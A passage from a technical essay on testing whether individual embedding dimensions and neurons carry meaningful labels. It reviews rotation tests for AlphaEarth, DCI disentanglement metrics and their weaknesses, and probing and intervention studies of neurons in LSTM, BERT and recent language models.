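The rotated dimensions are mixtures of the same maps, so they are about as smooth as the originals, and the test doesn't need artificial maps to allow for geography. It is narrower than the spatial null model because it tests only whether the original axes are better than others, given that the embedding as a whole is related to the variables. With a sample of 100,000 places, it would need about 1.7 million correlations, a modest job for one computer.

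If the original dimensions do much better than the rotated ones, the dictionary describes axes that training made special. Otherwise, "A57 follows rainfall" could still be true of the published dataset, whose axes are fixed, but we would have no reason to expect a similar dimension in a retrained model. It would also be more accurate to give the rainfall label to a direction fitted to rainfall than to A57.

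Retraining would be the most direct check on that last point, but training AlphaEarth took 56 hours on 512 of Google's specialised chips, so most of its users could not repeat it. Google DeepMind has two versions of the model, 2.0 and 2.1. If it trained them from separate random starting points, matching their axes on the same places would show whether anything like A57 appears in both.

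## Random-forest disentanglement scores on images with known factors

Nobody has a list of what AlphaEarth's dimensions encode, so a label such as "A57: precipitation" is hard to check. Researchers can test labelling methods more strictly on images that a program draws from known factors, such as an object's shape, size and position, because they know every factor's value in every image. The factors also usually vary independently, so a dimension that tracks one won't correlate with the others by accident.

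Researchers call an embedding disentangled if each dimension captures at most one factor. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposed a widely used measure of this, known as DCI after its three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Like Rahman's forest labels, DCI starts from a table of how important each dimension is for predicting each variable.

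### From importances to three scores

Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 images of a teapot, choosing two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue at random. They trained four models to summarise each image in ten numbers. To score a model with L dimensions on K factors, they:

1. Train one probe per factor, which predicts that factor from all L dimensions.
2. Record the importance $R_{ij}$ of dimension i for predicting factor j. With a lasso, this is the absolute size of the weight. With a random forest, it depends on how often the trees split on that dimension.
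3. Measure how concentrated the importances are, and how accurate the probes are.

The disentanglement of dimension i depends on how its importance is divided among the factors:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k} R_{ik}}, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

The sum is the negative of the entropy, so $D_i$ is 1 if the dimension matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average that weights each dimension by its share of the total importance. Completeness asks the reverse question, whether a factor depends on a single dimension:

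$$\tilde P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k} R_{kj}}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} \tilde P_{ij}\log_L \tilde P_{ij}$$

Informativeness is the probes' prediction error, so in the original version lower is better.

Suppose there are two factors, size and position, and a dimension has importances of 0.9 and 0.1 for them. Its disentanglement is

$$1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53$$

If two dimensions equal two independent factors, rotating them by 45 degrees gives each dimension importances of 0.5 and 0.5, and therefore a score of 0. A rotation of only 6.3 degrees gives importances of 0.9 and 0.1. A linear probe may predict both factors equally well from the original and rotated embeddings, because rotation doesn't affect it.

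After that small rotation, the first dimension still has a correlation of 0.994 with size. Most people would label it "size", so a disentanglement score of 0.53 does not necessarily mean that a dimension is hard to label. The score is low partly because it uses absolute weights. Permutation importance is proportional to the squared weight, so using it instead would change the shares to 0.988 and 0.012 and raise the score to about 0.9.

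*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to using entropy, because a good dimension may reflect one factor well and all the others equally poorly. With five factors, a dimension with 0.8 of its importance on one factor scores 0.69 if the rest falls on a single other factor, but 0.52 if the rest is spread evenly over the other four, though the second dimension seems no harder to name.

### How much the probe matters

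The four models in the teapot experiment were principal component analysis (PCA), a variational autoencoder (VAE), a β-VAE and InfoGAN. A VAE is an autoencoder that adds noise to the compressed vector. A β-VAE compresses more strongly than a standard VAE, to encourage separate factors. InfoGAN generates images from a vector and learns to recover the vector from the image.

| Model | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Prediction error, lasso | Prediction error, forest |
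|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Replacing the lasso with a random forest raised every model's disentanglement score by 0.16 to 0.24, even though the embeddings were unchanged. InfoGAN's clear lead over the β-VAE almost disappeared. Its probes had been the most accurate with the lasso, but with the forest they were less accurate than those of both VAEs.

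Some factors can't fit in one dimension. The teapot's horizontal angle is circular, so 359° and 1° are nearly the same view. InfoGAN represented it with three dimensions, two of which resembled a sine and a cosine. The direction a slope faces is also circular, which may be one reason Rahman's forests predicted it badly.

In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) found that the probe had a much larger effect. They used about a million photographs of a robot arm holding objects, with seven known factors. They scored trained models, the raw pixels, and two artificial embeddings made from the true factors, one with added noise and one that mixed all the factors evenly. Informativeness here is 1 minus the prediction error, so higher is better.

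| Embedding | Disentanglement, neural-network probe | Disentanglement, forest | Informativeness, neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factors plus noise | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| True factors, evenly mixed | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Image classifier trained on ImageNet | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

Raw pixels score more than twice as high on disentanglement as the β-VAE with the random-forest probe, but lower than the β-VAE with the neural-network probe. The two probes also used different importance measures (impurity importance for the forest, a permutation-based measure for the network), so we can't tell whether the probe or the measure caused the reversal.

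The forest's score for pixels may be partly correct, since a pixel in the corner might show only the background colour. But an image has thousands of pixel values, and neighbouring ones are nearly identical, so the probe for each factor can rely on its own set of pixels. Most pixels then matter to at most one probe, even if they carry information about several factors. The same could happen with any large, redundant embedding.

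Eastwood and colleagues added a score called explicitness, which measures how complex a probe has to be to extract the factors. It is 1 if the simplest probe does as well as the best one. The evenly mixed factors scored 1.0 with neural-network probes, the simplest of which is linear, but 0.72 with forests, which are less effective on mixtures.

Across 30 autoencoder embeddings, explicitness correlated at 0.96 with the accuracy of linear probes on 14 new tasks, while disentanglement correlated much more weakly. The choice of tasks helps explain this. The probes had to predict mixtures of the factors or whether a factor was above its median, which they can do as easily from mixed dimensions as from separate ones. Disentanglement should matter more for naming the dimensions.

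### Copies, mixtures and missing factors

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores themselves in *Who Guards the Guardians?*. They built embeddings directly from known factors, without training a model, so any wrong score had to come from the metric.

Exact copies of a dimension did not affect disentanglement, because each copy still predicts only one factor, but they can lower completeness. If eight copies in a 64-dimensional embedding are equally important for predicting a factor, that factor's completeness is 1 − log₆₄ 8 = 0.5. A lasso that happened to keep only one of the copies would give 1 for the same embedding.

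The scores were more seriously wrong for mixtures. When every dimension was a blend of all five factors, disentanglement should have stayed low however many blends there were, but it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten. A likely reason is that, among many blends, a few lie close to a single factor and the probe can use those. As a rough comparison, AlphaEarth has 64 dimensions and an effective dimension of about 13 in the US data, or about five dimensions per signal, so a high disentanglement score would be weak evidence that its dimensions are separate.

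The disentanglement score also depends on the probe. Suppose one factor is the cube of another and the embedding records each perfectly in its own dimension. A linear probe can predict each factor from its own dimension and ignore the other. But a tree uses only the order of the values, which cubing doesn't change, so it can't distinguish the two dimensions. It may divide the importance between them, which lowers the score of a perfect embedding.

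When an embedding omits some factors, its disentanglement score can depend on how the importances are scaled. For example, suppose an embedding's only dimension equals the first of ten independent factors. A lasso gives that dimension almost no weight for the other nine, so its disentanglement is 1 even though the embedding omits those nine factors. Forest software commonly rescales the importances to sum to 1 for each factor, even one that the forest can't predict. The dimension then has an importance of 1 for all ten factors, so its disentanglement is 0.

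Joshi and colleagues prove that the score approaches 1 when factors are missing, but it falls steadily in one of their experiments. A difference in scaling may explain this. *Unsupervised Disentanglement with Tensor Product Representations on the Torus* (2022) corrects the score by multiplying it by the ratio of the importance matrix's rank to the number of factors. That ratio would be 1/10 here.

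Unused dimensions can also make the score invalid. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports DCI scores of plus and minus infinity for several models with dead dimensions. If no probe uses a dimension, its importances sum to zero, and calculating its shares means dividing zero by zero. The weighted average should exclude such a dimension.

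In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026), giving a model more components than it needed lowered completeness on two of three image sets, while the factors stayed at least as predictable. For the same spread of information, extra dimensions slightly raise completeness, because the number of dimensions is the base of the logarithm in the score. A factor that depends equally on two dimensions scores 0.70 with ten dimensions in total and 0.80 with 30. The drop on those two sets therefore probably understates how far the information spread.

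### Twelve thousand trained models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors. They compared six kinds of VAE, each at six regularisation strengths with 50 random seeds per strength, and scored the models with six metrics. Their version of DCI used gradient-boosted trees.

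All the metrics except Modularity tended to rank the models similarly. They agreed strongly on dSprites, a set of simple black-and-white shapes, and on two of its variants, but only mildly on the other datasets. DCI disentanglement agreed closely with the mutual information gap (MIG), which measures how much more information the most informative dimension has about a factor than the second most informative one does.

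The kind of VAE explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Adding the strength of regularisation raised this to 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A model with poor settings often outscored one with good settings because it had a luckier seed. The settings that scored best on one seed beat randomly chosen settings about 81% of the time on another seed, but only 59% of the time on different images.

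So a well-separated dimension may be a chance result of a single training run. This applies most directly to small VAEs with ten dimensions. Embeddings from larger models may vary less between runs, but a label based on one trained model can't show whether they do.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of the project, compares two models that look about equally disentangled in images generated by varying each dimension. The first scored 0.66 on MIG and 0.77 on DCI, and the second scored 0.33 and 0.94, so the two metrics rank the models in opposite order. MIG is closer to completeness, because it falls when two dimensions encode the same factor but not when one dimension encodes two factors.

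Calculating the importance matrix differently also changed the ranking of the models, even when the formula applied to it stayed the same. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* recommends the DCI formula with both tree importances and mutual information. The scores were fairly stable with 10,000 labelled images and much less stable with 100.

### Why images alone can't identify the factors

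Locatello and colleagues also proved that no method can be sure of finding the true factors from images alone. Let z be two or more independent factors with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, yet

$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

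In other words, changing any one of the original factors changes all of the new ones.

Rotating independent factors that follow the same normal distribution mixes them into new factors that are also independent. This works for other distributions with an extra step. Suppose size and brightness are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. We convert each to the same normal distribution by rank, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert both back. A picture with size 0.9 and brightness 0.5 now has factors of 0.82 and 0.18. Across all pictures, the new factors are still independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

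One drawing program could take size and brightness as inputs, while another takes the two new factors, undoes the mixing and draws the same picture. Both programs produce any given picture equally often, so a model given only the pictures has no way to distinguish the programs. An embedding that separates the factors of one program mixes those of the other.

Despite the theorem, a model can disentangle factors in practice if its built-in assumptions suit the data. The contrastive-learning results described earlier relied on such assumptions about how the factors differ within a matching pair. AlphaEarth learns from rainfall and elevation data as well as images, but this doesn't guarantee that either variable gets its own dimension.

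### Newer metrics and self-supervised encoders

Later metrics have not solved these problems. Joshi and colleagues tested several, including two from 2023 and 2025, for whether the score stays the same when the factors become correlated, detects the loss of an independent factor, is unaffected by extra dimensions, and stays near zero for random numbers. None passed all four tests. The 62 papers they reviewed on recovering hidden factors most often used the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each factor with one dimension and averages the correlations. This metric resembles a dictionary based on rank correlation.

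That metric becomes unreliable when an embedding has more than about one dimension for every ten samples, because with many dimensions, one can correlate strongly by chance. This isn't a problem for satellite studies with a million samples, but it would be for a study that compared 4,096 neurons with a few hundred sentences, unless it checked the matches on new sentences.

*Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) applies three self-supervised encoders, VICReg, Barlow Twins and I-JEPA, to dSprites and 3D Shapes, and turns the known factors into yes-or-no tasks by splitting their values at a threshold. Tasks like these can show whether an embedding retains a factor, but not whether the embedding has a dimension for that factor.

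*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study that applied DCI and similar metrics to CLIP. CLIP models with higher disentanglement were more accurate on unfamiliar combinations of an attribute and an object. This is a correlation across models, so some other difference between them could explain it. Another limitation, according to the 2026 paper, is that the method assumes an embedding is a sum of separate parts for each word, which may not be true.

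### Correlated factors and incomplete lists

Drawn shapes are simpler than land, where the factors are correlated and nobody has a complete list of them. Joshi and colleagues derive how much correlation between factors can mislead. If a dimension is an equal mixture of two factors, its correlation with each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

where r is the correlation between the factors. This is 0.71 for independent factors and 0.95 for r = 0.8. A dimension that is half rainfall and half leaf area could therefore look like an excellent rainfall dimension. For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend the R² of a probe on the whole embedding, which is sound advice but doesn't help to label a single dimension.

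Some variables on a list may also be determined by others. In an electrical circuit, voltage is current times resistance, so an embedding that encodes current and resistance loses no information by omitting voltage. None of the metrics that Joshi and colleagues tested accounted for this kind of redundancy. Rahman's list has a similar overlap between elevation, slope and aspect.

The length of the list affects disentanglement too, because K is the base of the logarithm. Here are the two dimensions from the first example, with extra variables added for which they have no importance at all:

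| Variables on the list | Importances of 0.9 and 0.1 | Importances of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 26 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

With Rahman's 26 variables, a dimension divided equally between two of them would still score 0.79. Leaving a variable out can be even more misleading. A dimension that matters equally for rainfall and snow depth scores a perfect 1 for rainfall if snow depth isn't among the variables.

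Labels are becoming easier to obtain. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) used a vision-language model to label the factors in image sequences, and scores based on those labels ranked the methods almost exactly as scores based on the true labels did. But the sequences came from standard test sets with clear, separate factors, and a model that can recognise listed factors may still miss unlisted ones.

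Images with known factors could still provide a realistic test of the dictionary method. One analyst could select images from 3D Shapes so that some of its six factors are strongly correlated, then train a self-supervised model on those images. A second analyst, given only four of the factors, would label the dimensions by rank correlation and forest importance. The first analyst could then vary each of the two hidden factors while holding all the others fixed, and count how many labelled dimensions respond.

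## What single neurons in language models encode and what the model uses

Researchers have no list of true factors for ordinary text, as they do for computer-drawn images. They can instead change a neuron's value in a language model and see what the model writes. This tests whether the model uses the neuron, and the result often differs from what a probe suggests.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known single neuron in a language model comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained an LSTM, a kind of network common before transformers, to predict each next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels for which reviews were favourable. An LSTM reads text one step at a time and keeps a running summary, which in this model was 4,096 numbers.

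They then trained a linear classifier, with a lasso penalty on the absolute values of its weights, to recognise favourable reviews from the 4,096 numbers. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one was highly predictive by itself. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment.

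The lasso's selection of the unit is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the lasso may have dropped other units that carry the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the conclusion by retraining the classifier without the unit. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier's input | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
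|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All but the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy rose slightly on the Stanford data, but only by about two test sentences. The neuron alone was also about three points worse than the full set of units on the three collections of shorter texts, so IMDB was an unusually favourable test. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers for the Stanford data, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. These classifiers had the advantage of using 100 units instead of one, but their results do show that sentiment can be recovered from many parts of the vector.

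These results concern the classifier, and the language model could still depend on the unit. Radford and colleagues tested this more directly by fixing the unit's value while the model wrote. With the unit held at 1, the model produced favourable reviews, and at −1 it produced complaints, though some of these included favourable sentences. So the unit is strongly associated with sentiment and causally affects the model's writing, but it contributes little unique information to a classifier.

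"Sentiment of the review" may also be too broad a label for the unit. Radford and colleagues' plots show its value changing with the sentiment of the text as it goes along. Donnelly and Roegiest found that adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence cut the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. A classifier that averaged the units over the whole text still scored 89.13%.

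Two reproductions found a similar neuron with the opposite sign, so the neuron was not specific to one training run. This fits the design of an LSTM, whose gates act on each coordinate separately and so make its axes privileged.

### How many neurons a grammatical property needs

Other researchers looked for neurons systematically, by ranking all of them for a given property. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a linear probe to predict labels such as part of speech from the neurons of LSTM translation and language models. The probe minimised

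$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

where $l_i$ is the correct label of word i and θ holds the probe's weights. The first penalty is the lasso's and the second is ridge regression's. Together they favour a short list of neurons without forcing the probe to choose one from each correlated group. Dalvi and colleagues ranked the neurons for each label by the absolute size of their weights.

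The neuron count for a label is the number of top-weighted neurons that together hold 25% of the total weight. Categories with a small, fixed membership, such as months or question adverbs like "where", needed fewer than ten neurons. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen. The counts depend on the 25% cutoff and on the penalties, so the contrast between categories is more informative than the counts themselves.

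Their check on the ranking also showed redundancy, since even the lowest-ranked neurons supported a fairly good probe. For English parts of speech in the translation model, the probe was 93.5% accurate with all neurons, 69.8% when they set all but the top 10% to zero, and 15.8% when they kept only the bottom 10%. When they retrained the probe, it reached 89.1% with the top 10% and 80.6% with the bottom 10%. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising words, since giving each word its most common tag, without using the model, is right 91.6% of the time.

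Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to BERT and three other models. They pooled the neurons from all layers (9,984 in BERT) and looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that roughly matched the accuracy of the full set. Tagging parts of speech took about 400 neurons (4%), dividing sentences into phrases took 1,000 (10%), and a detailed form of syntactic tagging took 1,500 (15%). A control with random labels suggested that the smaller sets relied less on memorising words.

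For that last task, however, the ranking made little difference. When the other 80% of BERT's neurons were set to zero, the top 20% gave 75% accuracy and a random 20% gave 71%. Durrani and colleagues also chose the penalties partly to widen the gap between top and bottom neurons, so the top neurons doing better is not fully independent evidence for the ranking.

### Adding one neuron at a time

Greedy selection avoids using weights. It finds the most informative neuron, then the neuron that adds the most information to the first, and so on. With an ordinary probe, picking 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions would take 768 training runs for the first, 767 for the second, and 37,175 in total.

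Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, needed only one. For each value v of a property, such as past or present tense, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the vectors of words with that value. For any subset C of dimensions, the probability of v is then

$$p(v \mid h_C) \propto p(v)\,\mathcal{N}\big(h_C \mid \mu_{v,C},\, \Sigma_{v,C}\big)$$

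The mean $\mu_{v,C}$ and covariance $\Sigma_{v,C}$ are the full versions with the entries for the other dimensions deleted, so no retraining is necessary. Across 36 languages, capturing a property took about 35 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's last layer and about ten in fastText, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector. Adding more dimensions helped little.

The counts of 35 and 400 are compatible because Torroba Hennigen and colleagues counted dimensions in one layer for one property with a few values, while Durrani and colleagues counted neurons in every layer for a full set of part-of-speech tags and required nearly full accuracy. The normal distribution also fits some dimensions only roughly, and greedy selection can miss those dimensions even if they are informative. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) proposes a different probe that also works for any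 subset of dimensions after one round of training.

Greedy selection also skips neurons that duplicate ones already selected, because they add no new information. The list can therefore omit neurons that encode the property as well as those it includes.

### A strong probe can hide a poor ranking

These studies judged a ranking of neurons by how well a probe did with the top-ranked ones, usually the same kind of probe that had produced the ranking. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) separated the ranking method from the probe used to judge it. Their experiments covered nine languages, 13 grammatical properties and three layers of a multilingual version of BERT, giving 156 test cases with each layer counted separately.

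They compared the weight-based ranking (Linear), the greedy one (Gaussian) and a new one without a probe (Probeless). Probeless averages the vectors of the words with each value of the property and ranks the neurons by how far those averages differ:

$$r_j = \sum_{z,z'} \lvert q_j(z) - q_j(z')\rvert$$

Here $q_j(z)$ is the average activation of neuron j over words with value z. They ran both the linear and the Gaussian probe on each ranking, its reverse, and a random ranking, for seven rankings in total.

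In a little under half of the cases, every ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking, as expected. In most of the others, the choice of probe mattered more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe with a random or even reversed list beat the linear probe with its own best neurons, while in other cases the Gaussian probe failed badly and the linear probe won with a reversed list. Testing each ranking only with its own method's probe could therefore have made a ranking look better because its probe was stronger.

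With the probe held fixed, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons and the linear ranking for larger ones. The linear probe did better with the first few neurons from the Gaussian ranking than with the first few from its own. The Gaussian probe did worse on the random-label control, which suggests that part of its high accuracy came from memorising words.

### Changing the neurons the rankings chose

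Antverg and Belinkov then tested whether the model uses the information these neurons encode. They split the model at a chosen layer into an encoder E, which turns a word into a vector h, and a remainder D, which turns h into a predicted word. They changed h in only the top-ranked neurons to get h′, and compared D(h′) with D(h). A successful intervention had to change only the targeted property, so one on tense should turn "makes" into "made", not "prepared".

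Setting neurons to zero did very little. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output. When they zeroed more, the model mostly produced common words or stray punctuation. So they tried shifting each selected neuron towards its average for the other value of the property:

$$h_j' = h_j + \alpha_j\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big)$$

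The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and decreases for lower-ranked ones. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons chosen by Probeless changed the gender but kept the word in 37% of predictions, while zeroing the same number of neurons did so in none.

The next table shows how often the shift worked in this specific way in layer 12, at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping. The number of neurons changed is in brackets.

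| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking, which was best for small probes, was worst here, and Probeless usually did best with fewer neurons. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, Linear and Probeless were about equal and Gaussian again did worse. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the neurons that encode a property overlap with those the model uses but are not the same.

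That is probably right, but the comparison favours Probeless. The size of each shift depends on the difference between the averages, and Probeless selects the neurons where this difference is largest, so for a property with two values it moves the vector further than any other ranking would with the same number of neurons. Some of its advantage may come from this larger shift. Zeroing doesn't have this bias, and it showed no clear difference between the rankings. Giving every ranking the same total shift would be a fairer test.

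Redundancy is another possible explanation. If the rest of the model uses several copies of a signal, an intervention has to change most of them to have much effect. Probeless ranks the copies equally high, but greedy selection picks one and leaves the others unchanged.

### Selective units and the harm from deleting them

Researchers had already found a similar mismatch in image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

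$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss rose on test images.

The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm done by deleting it was only 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. In a larger network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so deleting the more selective units tended to do less harm. Many units with an obvious "meaning" could be deleted with almost no effect.

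One reply was that overall performance is the wrong thing to measure. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that deleting a unit could severely reduce accuracy on particular classes. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, losing 30 percentage points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.03 points. The damage was more concentrated on a few classes when the study deleted real units than when it deleted directions from a random rotation of them, which supports the idea that the units are specialised. The units had only a small advantage over random directions in overall accuracy.

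Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected that deleting units shows what a trained network depends on, but not whether it needed selective units to learn the task. They added a term to the training loss that raised or lowered selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises their result as showing that networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selectivity matters in the first epochs of training. A unit's label could therefore be accurate but describe a stage of learning more than the unit's role in the finished network.

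### Back-up units and unnatural values

A model may use a unit even if deleting it does no harm, because another unit may already hold the same information or a later part of the network may compensate for the damage. In transformers, Kevin Wang and colleagues found "backup" attention heads that take over when the main ones are removed, and Thomas McGrath and colleagues found later layers compensating for deleted ones, which they called the Hydra effect. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) also reports that models use later layers to recover from changes to early ones. Deleting units in groups helps in both cases, if the analyst can find the whole group.

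The opposite error is also possible, because an intervention can do harm merely by setting a unit to a value it never normally takes. Morcos and colleagues found that setting a unit to its average did more damage than setting it to zero, possibly because their networks use ReLU, which makes zero a normal value for many units. In other networks zero can be unusual, so no setting is neutral in every network.

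*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) sets each neuron to the 1st or 99th percentile of its own observed values, which keeps it within its observed range. Antverg and Belinkov's coefficient of 8 moves a neuron that starts at its average value past the target average by seven times the distance between the two averages. A change that large can show that the rest of the model responds to a neuron, but not that it relies on the neuron at ordinary values.

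### Neurons in current language models

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives a clear example of setting neurons to an unnatural value, in this case zero. Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, choose a country's capital from two options, and selected the 12 neurons whose deletion hurt its performance most. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions.

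But replacing the 12 values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons barely varied between questions. Their typical size was 2.53 and their typical deviation was 0.12, so zero was about 20 deviations from their usual values. The model depended on a nearly constant signal that carried no detectable information about Paris or any other answer, which a random-neuron control could not have revealed.

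In a second experiment, three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to identify Simba first and then Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 tests, while copying the values of random neurons never did.

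Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 8 of the 28 successful tests, a single neuron was enough to change the preferred answer, and the smallest sufficient subset never had more than eight neurons. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer. These alternatives were more common when the model's initial confidence was low, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data. The groups had far less effect on other questions, which suggests that they are linked to the content. But copying values from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption.

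Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for a complete set of neurons for making verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their effect, kept the top ones and set all the others to their averages. If m is the model's preference for the correct verb form, a set C has a faithfulness of

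$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where ∅ means that every neuron is at its average. They also did the reverse, setting only the neurons in C to their averages. With about 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 in the model, the set did nearly as well as the full model, and without those neurons the preference almost disappeared. The second result is important because it shows that no back-up elsewhere made up for the loss.

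The model normally answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In most of 50 such questions about US state capitals, rescaling one neuron to between zero and twice its usual value was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

These neurons differ from the BERT "neurons" in the older studies. Each transformer layer contains a small network that expands the vector, applies an activation function to each coordinate and mixes the results into a shorter output. Arora and colleagues used the coordinates just after the activation function, which sets the axes apart from other directions because it acts on each coordinate separately. When they used the output dimensions instead, they needed about 100 times as many. The older BERT studies used layer outputs, where little besides the outlier dimensions sets the axes apart. An AlphaEarth dimension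 is also an output, so the success of single neurons in Llama is not a reason to expect equally clear roles for A57 or A26.

Researchers still use correlation to rank neurons, alongside interventions. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) scores neurons both by how much the correct answer's log-probability falls when a neuron is silenced and by how much knowing the neuron's value reduces uncertainty about a label. The second score doesn't require running the model with the neuron silenced, so the two can disagree.

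### When the decoder is not public

For AlphaEarth, the counterpart of D is the set of decoders. With access to them, an analyst could test whether they use A57 for rainfall:

1. Take the embedding of a real place and replace its A57 value with that of another place that is similar in the other 63 dimensions. Rescale the vector to length 1.
2. Run the decoders on the original and the altered vector.
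3. Check whether the reconstructed rainfall changes while elevation, temperature and the rest stay about the same.
4. Repeat this for many places, for the other dimensions and for random directions, with shifts of equal size.

Google publishes the embeddings without the decoders. An analyst could train a substitute decoder on the public vectors, but it would be another probe and might rely on different dimensions than the original.

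The analyst can still infer indirectly that the decoder uses A57 if the other dimensions can't replace it. Suppose the original decoder reconstructs rainfall with an R² of 0.85, and the best possible probes reach 0.9 with all 64 dimensions but only 0.6 without A57. The decoder must then be using A57, because the other 63 dimensions don't contain enough information to reach 0.85. This inference holds only if the probes can extract everything the decoder could and all the scores are for the same places and rainfall data. If the probes still reach 0.89 without A57, the decoder might use A57 heavily or ignore it.

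It is easier to tell whether a dimension is used in a search engine's text embeddings, where the only step after the embedding is often a dot product. Dimension j then adds exactly $u_j v_j$ to the similarity of texts u and v, so anyone can calculate its effect on a ranking. This shows whether the search engine uses the dimension, but not what the dimension means.

Google could also answer the question for AlphaEarth without releasing the decoders by running the intervention itself and publishing the average effect of each dimension on each reconstructed variable.

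## Sparse features in place of raw dimensions

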